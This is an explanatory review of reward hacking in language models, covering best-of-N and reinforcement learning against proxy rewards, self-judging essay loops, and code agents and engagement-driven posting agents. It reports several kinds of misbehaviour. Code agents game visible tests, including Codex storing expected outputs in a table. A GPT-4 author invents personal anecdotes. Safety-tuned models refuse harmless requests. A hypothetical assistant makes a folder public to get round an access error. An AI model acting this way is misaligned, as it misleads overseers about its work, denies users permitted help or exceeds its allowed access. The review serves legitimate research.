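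Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with one that uses Perspective's scores to construct its training data. The share of toxic outputs from a smaller Llama model fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with the Perspective-based method and to 11.4% with theirs, so access to the evaluator was evidently not necessary for a good score.

Chatbot developers usually care about safety in a broader sense than politeness, and the evasive answer in that setting is a refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and an experiment in which the developers trained a chatbot for safety by reinforcement learning. They evaluated the chatbot with a large language model as judge and a separate safety classifier, WildGuard, rather than with Qwen3Guard, "to mitigate risks of metric hack". They also tracked how often the chatbot refused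 requests and how well it performed on general tasks.

Tracking refusals matters because a second safety classifier may score them favorably, as the first one does. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined training data for such classifiers, including WildGuard's, and found that answers to harmful prompts were almost always labeled "unharmful" if they contained a refusal. A classifier could learn from this that an apology makes an answer safe, whatever follows it.

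A model optimised for safety can learn a similar shortcut. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious answers among its examples of reward hacking against a learned reward model. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that training a safety component only on adversarial prompts can teach it to put a refusal in front of every answer. In one example, the added refusal led Llama 3.1 70B to refuse a school maths problem about children following an ice cream truck, which it would otherwise have solved correctly. This habit would have counted as a success on a test set containing only harmful requests.

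## Best-of-N and reinforcement learning against a learned reward model

Human ratings are expensive, so most of the experiments described so far compared the proxy score with human judgement at only a few points, if at all. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a large reward model, whose score stood in for the true objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they tracked this score alongside the proxy score for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, regularly enough that two short formulas describe it.

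### A model in place of the raters

The large reward model, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The experiment treated its scores as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues had a language model answer a wide range of requests and used the gold model to pick the better of two answers to the same request. They collected 100,000 such comparisons and used them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict the gold model's choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

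The researchers then optimised the language model's answers against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. In one example, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy has 12 million parameters.

| Drafts (N) | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
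| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy gave the right answer the highest score among 10 drafts, but gave a worse one the highest score among 30. As the last two rows show, results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

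### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original model's. For best-of-N it depends only on the number of drafts:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This follows from ranking all possible drafts by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N drafts lands at position u with density N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning drafts. Since log u averages −1/N for the winners, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 nats for 100 drafts and 10 nats for 60,000.

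The formulas for the gold score R use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original model's score to 0:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms, and they note that the second probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

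With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-N formula gives the following values.

| Drafts (N) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67, near N = 43, and falls back to zero at d = α/β ≈ 3.33, near N = 180,000, where the selected draft is no better than a random one. Ten drafts are enough for more than 90% of the possible gain, so stopping well before the peak loses little. Drawing 1,000 drafts loses a fifth of the possible gain and takes 957 more drafts than stopping at the peak.

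With the same two numbers, the formula for reinforcement learning would peak only at d ≈ 10.3. The fitted coefficients differ between the methods, so the later peak doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer. It uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, because each training step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed. A limit on KL divergence that suits one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for the other. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold score but reached a higher peak.

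Gao and colleagues use two of the four variants of Goodhart's law to help explain the curves. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers become increasingly unlike those in the proxy's training data.

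### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all sizes, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives an average loss of 0.693. A developer with few ratings can't make up for the shortage by training longer. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the average loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

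A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level. But the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which amounts to early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The penalty can still be valuable, since Reinforce-Detoxify collapsed without one.

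They calculated that collecting fresh labels during training should do more. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single proxy is β · d · log k. With β = 0.3, d = 10 and k = 4 stages, it is about 4.2 standard deviations of the gold score. This calculation assumes that distances add up and that α and β stay the same in every stage. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

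### What the gold model can't show about people

The experiment shows that over-optimisation can happen without careless or inconsistent raters. The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, and proxies trained on tens of thousands of its choices still failed under strong optimisation. Using the gold model instead of human raters also made it affordable to measure the true score at hundreds of points.

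But the gold model imitates human raters imperfectly, and raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. The experiment doesn't capture either kind of error. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the right answer. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 and may share some errors. If both overrate long, confident answers, the gold score will keep rising after human readers have started to object. Quality as judged by people could therefore peak before the gold score does, and no value of N or d carries over to another system.

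Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the largest data set contained 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. This fits their results with an R² of 97% to 99%, meaning that it accounts for nearly all of the variation.

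According to this law, the gain stops growing once K exceeds log M, because the data can't support any more optimisation. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the number of drafts worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows very slowly with more comparisons. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 35%. The study gives a rule for matching optimisation to data, but it again used a model as the judge, so it adds no new evidence about human readers.

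### When wrong answers have the more variable scores

In the first section's example with normally distributed errors, more drafts never reduced quality because the evaluator's error varied equally for good and bad drafts. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, drop this assumption for questions with a right answer. Suppose that the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse. The turn comes at around

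N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For example, let right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Then N* is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it is only about 7. (N* is roughly where the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's, which needn't be the exact peak.)

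The result depends on the average scores when there are few drafts and on the extreme scores when there are many. A developer who tests a reward model on pairs of answers can therefore learn whether a second draft will help but not what a thousandth will do. Yano and colleagues also show that accuracy can follow the opposite pattern, falling at first and then recovering. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that heavy-tailed score distributions make best-of-N especially prone to reward hacking and call for more pessimism, which means marking down answers whose scores are uncertain.

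### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces caution, a simple correction for best-of-N based on pessimism. It estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and subtracts a penalty from its score.

It uses the reward model's own internal description of a text, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. Yu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict this description for typical answers, which the language model had written to ordinary training questions. The small network predicts well for similar texts and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

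r(x) − λ · ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²,

where r(x) is the reward model's score for answer x, T(x) its internal description, P(x) the small network's prediction, and λ the strength of the penalty.

They tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B, sampling up to 512 answers per question. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and BigBench-Hard (difficult tasks from other fields). They had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

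| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the reward model at N = 512. It also beat best-of-N with the ideal number of drafts. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement with N as monotonic, but their table still shows a small decline of 1.5 points from the peak.

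On the two harder sets, familiarity alone did best, so adding the reward model's score made the selection worse. The drop to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is the most extreme case of reward hacking in these experiments. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the reward model giving high scores to detailed, step-by-step answers whether or not they are correct. In one GSM8K example, a long and wrong calculation about laundry ranked first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

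That answer also ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues observe that the penalty favours answers in the familiar format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

The penalty works only if the small network doesn't predict too accurately. The versions that best predicted the internal descriptions gave lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well. Having the network predict the output of a random network instead also gave lower accuracy, 74.9% at N = 512 with a penalty weight of 0.8, compared with 81.0% for caution.

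Caution protects against strange answers but does little about bad answers that look ordinary. The last draft of the library comment was a typical polite reply, so a penalty for unfamiliar text would hardly have lowered its score. The method would help more against the gibberish in Reinforce-Detoxify.

Another option is to combine several reward models, so that an answer has to exploit errors in more than one of them to score well. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calibrate the weights in such a combination and report that this makes selection more robust without hurting performance. Yu and colleagues object to such ensembles because good reward models are expensive to train, and they cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

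### Win rate and a limit on selection

Whether best-of-N is a bad method depends partly on how one measures success. In 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues proved that it can fall short of the best achievable average reward and proposed a more complicated replacement. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measured success by win rate, which is how often the selected answer is better than one drawn at random from the original model, with ties counting half. They consider win rate more natural because people usually compare answers rather than assigning them numerical rewards.

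They let ε be the chance that the reward model and the true objective disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. They proved that, with the right N, no other way of choosing among the drafts can in general improve on best-of-N's win rate by more than a logarithmic factor. But their bound on best-of-N's shortfall contains a term proportional to N · ε, which eventually dominates as N increases, so reward hacking remains possible.

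Win rate makes best-of-N look better because it ignores how bad the losses are. Suppose 95 of 100 selected answers are better than the alternative by 1 point each, and 5 are worse by 30 points each. The win rate is 95%, but the average change is (95 − 150)/100 = −0.55 points. Win rate may be the better guide for a chatbot that drafts recipes, but when a loop posts comments under people's names, a 5% chance of a disastrous rewrite matters more than many small improvements.

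Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that limits reward hacking. The system draws N answers, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and picks one of these at random. Plain best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the original model. The variant caps this factor at about M, however large N is.

In the first section's example, the blind spot cut the winner's expected quality to about 1.0 with 1,000 drafts. With M = 20, the system would instead choose at random from the top 50. On average one of the 1,000 drafts hits the blind spot, so the system would pick such a draft only about 2% of the time, raising expected quality to about 1.4. Without the blind spot, however, this variant would reach only about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for plain best-of-N.

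Sriraman and Block concede that their variant may be too conservative in practice. Their paper is purely theoretical. They prove that the bound on the variant's shortfall doesn't grow with N, but a developer still has to choose M, and a bad choice leaves the same error as a badly chosen N. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual method wherever performance doesn't have to keep improving with N.

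### Revising at uncertain points

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested GGRO, a method closer to a refinement loop. When the language model is very uncertain about the next token while writing, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to find a token that should raise the reward, inserts it, and has the language model continue from there. After a few attempts, it keeps the version of the passage with the highest reward.

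The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model of the same size. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the unaided model answered 44.1% correctly. Best-of-64 reached 52.5% and GGRO 54.0%.

Lin and Zhang then varied the amount of computation. As best-of-N went from 2 to 48 drafts, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept climbing. With GGRO, the reward rose moderately and levelled off, and accuracy kept rising up to the maximum of eight attempts per passage. They argue that a search over so few candidates rarely reaches the extreme scores where the reward model's errors dominate.

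This is plausible, but GGRO's curve may not have reached its peak. The gradient also contributed little to accuracy. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and chose the best of several ordinary continuations of each passage, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 52.9%. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and a weaker reward model, GGRO's lead over best-of-64 shrank to 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

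GGRO did better on safety. When an attacker wrote the beginning of the model's answer to a harmful request, the attack succeeded 26.2% of the time with GGRO and 34.3% with best-of-64. But GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, including one for Minnie Mouse's home address. Best-of-64 refused 0.4%, and the unaided model refused 6.0%.

### How serious is the problem?

The researchers disagree about this, even though Adam Block co-wrote the 2025 criticism of best-of-N, the paper on caution and the partial defence based on win rate. Sriraman and Block think the general advice against best-of-N is overstated, and point out that in the 2025 experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat its more complicated rival. Yu and colleagues say reward hacking can make a reward model worse than useless on difficult problems. Aouad and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with long-running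 AI agents.

The benchmark results are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, best-of-64 was still 8.4 points better than no selection, even though accuracy had peaked at a smaller N. On BigBench-Hard, best-of-N selection with a different reward model eliminated nearly all of the accuracy. The size of the loss evidently depends on how well the reward model suits the task.

Much of the disagreement is about tuning. If a developer can find the right N, the decline at larger N does little harm. All of these benchmarks have an answer key, so finding it takes only a few test runs. A developer who wants civil or well-written text has no answer key and would need people to judge the selected texts at several values of N.

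## Essays revised for a language-model judge

A single language model can both write and grade the text in a refinement loop. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested such a loop on college application essays and, unlike in the gold-model experiments, paid people to grade every version. When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose and stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round.

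### One model in two roles

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays by human writers. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author, with different instructions for each role. In each round, the judge graded the current essay and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it in response. Neither role's instructions mentioned that the other was a language model.

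The judge and the human graders used a rubric with four items: style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions, which means grammar and punctuation. They scored each item and the essay as a whole from 1 to 10. Because both had the same criteria, a gap between their scores should come from how they applied the rubric. (The judge's printed replies also contain a score for originality, which the published rubric lacks, so the match may not have been perfect.)

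Every loop ran for exactly five rounds, so an essay that was at its best after one round still went through four more. In each round, the judge had to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author had to make real changes.

The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds of their exchange. The 23 essays and four combinations of these settings gave 92 series per model, each with an original and five revisions. Three people graded each essay. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and Pan and colleagues first tested them on essays of known quality. No grader saw two versions from the same series, so none could credit an essay merely for having changed since the last round.

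### Where the scores parted

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 scored the revisions much higher than the humans did. The two agreed well on only one rubric item, conventions, where both scores kept rising. The human scores for style, depth and detail stopped rising after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

A likely reason is that grammar has fairly definite rules, so a model that corrects a comma has improved the text. Depth is harder to verify, because a model can add sentences that merely sound reflective and the judge may accept them.

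The paper prints one complete GPT-3.5 series. In the original essay, a student who leads a choral speaking team waits for 29 members who never come and learns that a leader should inspire people rather than force them. The judge scored the versions as follows.

| Version | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Revision 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
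| Revision 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge criticised the original for a lack of vivid sensory description. The first revision mostly changed the wording and even removed an image, replacing "a shadow enveloping me" with a mention of the student's disappointment. The judge still praised the revision's vivid descriptions and raised the score for detail from 5 to 8.

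The third revision is identical to the second, although the author's instructions forbade copying. Its score for detail still fell from 9 to 7, so part of each score is noise. The fourth revision cut the student's closing joke, which had revealed that the team finished in the top three, and added general statements about empathy and inclusion. Three of the five scores went up. The paper doesn't include the human grades for this series, but many readers would probably regret losing the joke.

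### The same judge without the history

GPT-3.5 gave inflated scores only when it took part in the loop, which counts against the explanation that it has different taste in essays from people. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation with an offline judge, a copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time without the earlier exchange. Its feedback never reached the author. The human graders had worked under the same conditions, and the offline judge's scores for the revised essays stayed close to theirs.

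The length of the history mattered less than whether the author and judge had the same history. The table shows the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores for each of the four combinations.

| | Judge sees 1 round | Judge sees 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Author sees 1 round | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| Author sees 3 rounds | No significant gap | Largest gap |

The length of the history alone can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs saw more history in total than the pair that saw one round each. But when both roles saw the same history, a longer history did widen the gap.

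Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge, because they run on the same model, are prone to the same misreadings of the rubric and the same shortcuts. As their shared history grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles make up a smaller part of each prompt. The two then work from almost the same input, and the author tends to write text that the judge wrongly rates as good.

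The offline result complicates this explanation because the offline judge was the same model and didn't overrate the essays. The blind spots must therefore depend on what the model has just read as well as on its training. The evidence for the effect of shared history is also weak, since each combination had only 23 series and a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

A later experiment, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), gives some support for keeping the judge away from the history. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that were found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original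 session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh one. Song's first version claimed that the fresh review was significantly better than the single review, but Song withdrew the claim after failing to verify one run's records. The study is therefore better evidence against repeated review in one conversation than against shared history in general.

*CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, provides newer evidence of shared blind spots. One of its judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also written some of the texts. Relative to the consensus of three human raters, its scores were 0.45 points higher for its own texts than for those of other model families, and 0.52 points higher for texts by related models. The two figures don't differ significantly, so the bias seems to extend to the whole family. A developer who picks a judge from the same family as the author model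 may therefore gain little independence. However, these texts had not gone through a refinement loop, so the result doesn't show how much revision would add to the bias.

### GPT-4 and an invented friend

With GPT-4, the judge still scored the essays higher than people did, but the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues conclude that stronger models may be less susceptible, but leave the question to future work.

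The printed GPT-4 series suggests a reason for caution, because the revisions add personal details that are not in the original. The original is a short, general text about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. In the second revision, the author added one about a lonely semester at college. The third added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and the judge gave it 10 on every item.

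In a college application, these inventions would be lies. The human graders couldn't detect them because they never compared a revision with its original. Their scores were the best measure of quality in the experiment, but truthfulness wasn't one of the four items they scored. A single example can't show how often GPT-4 invented material, but if it did so often, part of the improvement that people saw came with a loss of truthfulness, much as posts revised for engagement can become more toxic.

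### Code agents and held-out tests

GPT-4 dates from 2023, but much stronger models still raise a proxy score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The best measurements come from programming, where researchers can use hidden tests as the true objective.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 revise programs for 100 steps (*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, ICLR workshop, 2026). The models saw a public score after each step, and the researchers treated a second, private score as the true one.

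The tasks in KernelBench are to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score measured each program's speed in isolation, and the private score measured how fast a complete model trained with the program built in. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests. Its public score covered a few test cases, and its private score covered the full set. Zhao and colleagues counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench.

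Longer loops made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved on the public measure but not on the private one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

This definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include cases where the agent exploited nothing. If a small program takes up 2% of a model's training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and a slight overhead from integrating the faster version can cancel that gain. Other edits are clear exploits, such as speeding up a program by disabling the gradients that a model needs to learn.

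The three models' rates of reward hacking don't follow a ranking by strength. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%), while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%).

Zhao and colleagues also tried having the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking whenever it reached a new best score. The rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. The reviewer was the same model as the author and read the same history, as in the essay loop.

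*SpecBench* (2026) compared more models on 30 larger tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the task description already requires. Almost all models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the held-out tests, which agrees with the GPT-4 result, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible tests. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points.

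In the most extreme case, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later it used an existing compiler to calculate the expected outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

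The design of the loop can matter as much as the model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite the code that controls a research agent, and kept only the rewrites that improved results on hidden data. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash throughout. Its rate of reward hacking on KernelBench, which was not used to select rewrites, fell from 55% to 32%, or from about 21 of 38 comparisons to 12. All three studies come from Weco AI, a company that develops such agents.

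### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Unlike the code agents, which optimised against tests, the essay author optimised against a judge's opinion. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied such judges on GSM8K's school maths problems. The judges had no reference answer, but Zhou checked the final answers against a hidden answer key.

In Zhou's self-play loop, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two iterations, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed, so the inflated acceptance rate came from optimising for the judge's approval.

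The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou suppressed the model's usual reasoning so that it would make many mistakes. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate then exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a) · f − a · m.

Since f is at most 1, this gap can't be larger than 1 − a, where a is the accuracy. With an accuracy of about 0.2, the limit is 0.8, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.74. When the models could reason step by step, their accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

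When a stronger author gets most answers right, the loop has few errors to exploit, so the author can appear safer even if the judge is no better. The gap can return on problems hard enough to lower the author's accuracy again.

Using a stronger judge helped only somewhat. Zhou had other models judge the same wrong answers, and the table shows the percentage they accepted in one of the three runs.

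| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play, so models from different companies can share blind spots. But acceptance rose by only 9 points for Llama, compared with 26 for the judge used in training, so part of the exploit was specific to that judge.

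Training against all three judges at once raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which was not used in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Combining judges is therefore a weak safeguard once the loop optimises against all of them.

When the judge was told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1%, although the other answer was visible throughout. The offline essay judge had a similar problem. Qwen3 could solve the problems and GPT-3.5 could grade the essays, but other text in the prompt distorted both models' verdicts.

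Having the judge commit to a solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. When the judge chose among 16 programs, this step reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou's models are small by current standards, and even they didn't always produce inflated scores. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge, scores became inflated in three of five runs.

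Neither Zhou nor the Weco AI researchers had people read prose after each round, so it is uncertain how much the strongest current models would overrate their own essays. Zhou's remedy doesn't apply directly to essays, because an essay has no final answer for a judge to commit to. Zhou proposes having judges commit to a rubric instead, but hasn't tested this.

Improving the rubric may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that, without any hint, learned to imitate keywords the judge was sensitive to, because this raised the score more easily than doing the task precisely. The researchers also tried to make a code-quality judge agree with expert labels for 54 repositories. Four rounds of refining the rubric brought no progress, and the only gain came from constraining the order in which the judge generated its output.

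## Posts revised for engagement that became more toxic

In the essay loop, the judge overrated the quality it was scoring. A loop can also do harm when its score is accurate, because raising one quality may worsen another that isn't scored. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, using an agent that writes posts for Twitter. (They are a different team from the Pan, He and colleagues of the essay experiment.) The agent's task was to increase engagement, such as likes and replies. Its posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

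### Earlier posts as a starting point

The experiment simulated the feedback, so no Twitter users took part. In each cycle, the agent writes a post and receives feedback on its engagement. It then retrieves its earlier posts into the context window, the text a model reads before it writes, and uses them as a starting point for the next post. The model's weights stay the same, so it can learn from the feedback only through the text in its context window.

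An account that campaigns against the library cut might develop as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Text | Engagement | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library loses a third of its money in March. | 12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | The council is taking a third of the library's money. Why did nobody ask us? | 31 | 0.06 |
| 3 | The council is robbing our children to pay for its own offices. | 85 | 0.31 |
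| 4 | Anyone who voted for this cut hates children and belongs in jail. | 140 | 0.72 |

Nobody told the agent to be abusive, and each post is only a little angrier than the last successful one. The third post also adds a claim about offices that may be false. The engagement figures could still all be correct.

Pan, Jones and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, which they define as a model in use creating negative side effects while optimising an objective that may be only implicit in its task. Their conference poster, *Feedback Loops With LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, contrasts this with traditional reward hacking, which appears during training and typically in specialised agents. A general-purpose language model can also use sparse feedback, so a few results may be enough to change what it writes.

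*LCO* (2026), which proposes a method for preventing such side effects, reuses the tweet topics from this experiment. It has a GPT-4 agent write the tweets and GPT-3.5 score their engagement. It measures whether toxicity grows over a series of tweets with Kendall's coefficient. To calculate this, take every pair of tweets, subtract the number of pairs in which the later tweet is less toxic from the number in which it is more toxic, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. For example, five tweets with toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.20 form ten pairs. Toxicity rises in nine pairs and falls in one, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

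This measure detects a steady trend even when the individual changes are small, but it ignores their size. A series that rises at every step gets the maximum of 1 whether it goes from 0.01 to 0.05 or from 0.1 to 0.9, although only the second rise would worry most readers.

### Output refinement and policy refinement

The Twitter agent is an example of output refinement, in which the model repeatedly revises a text. Pan, Jones and colleagues also describe policy refinement, in which the model changes its course of action. In their example, an AI assistant gets errors from its software tools. It finds ways around the errors and completes more of its users' tasks, but some of its new actions violate safety constraints.

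Suppose a user asks an assistant to share a report with a colleague, and the system returns an error saying the colleague has no access to the folder. The assistant could ask the user what to do. If it makes the whole folder public instead, the colleague gets the report and the task counts as complete, but strangers can now read everything else in it. The error message led the assistant to replace a safe action with an unsafe one that achieves the same goal, although no text became worse.

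*LCO* tests policy refinement with ToolEmu, a data set of tasks for assistants with simulated tools. The risks in these tasks include privacy leaks and financial loss, so a toxicity classifier would not help.

### Harm from an accurate score

Engagement and toxicity are two different qualities, and both can rise even if the agent measures engagement perfectly.

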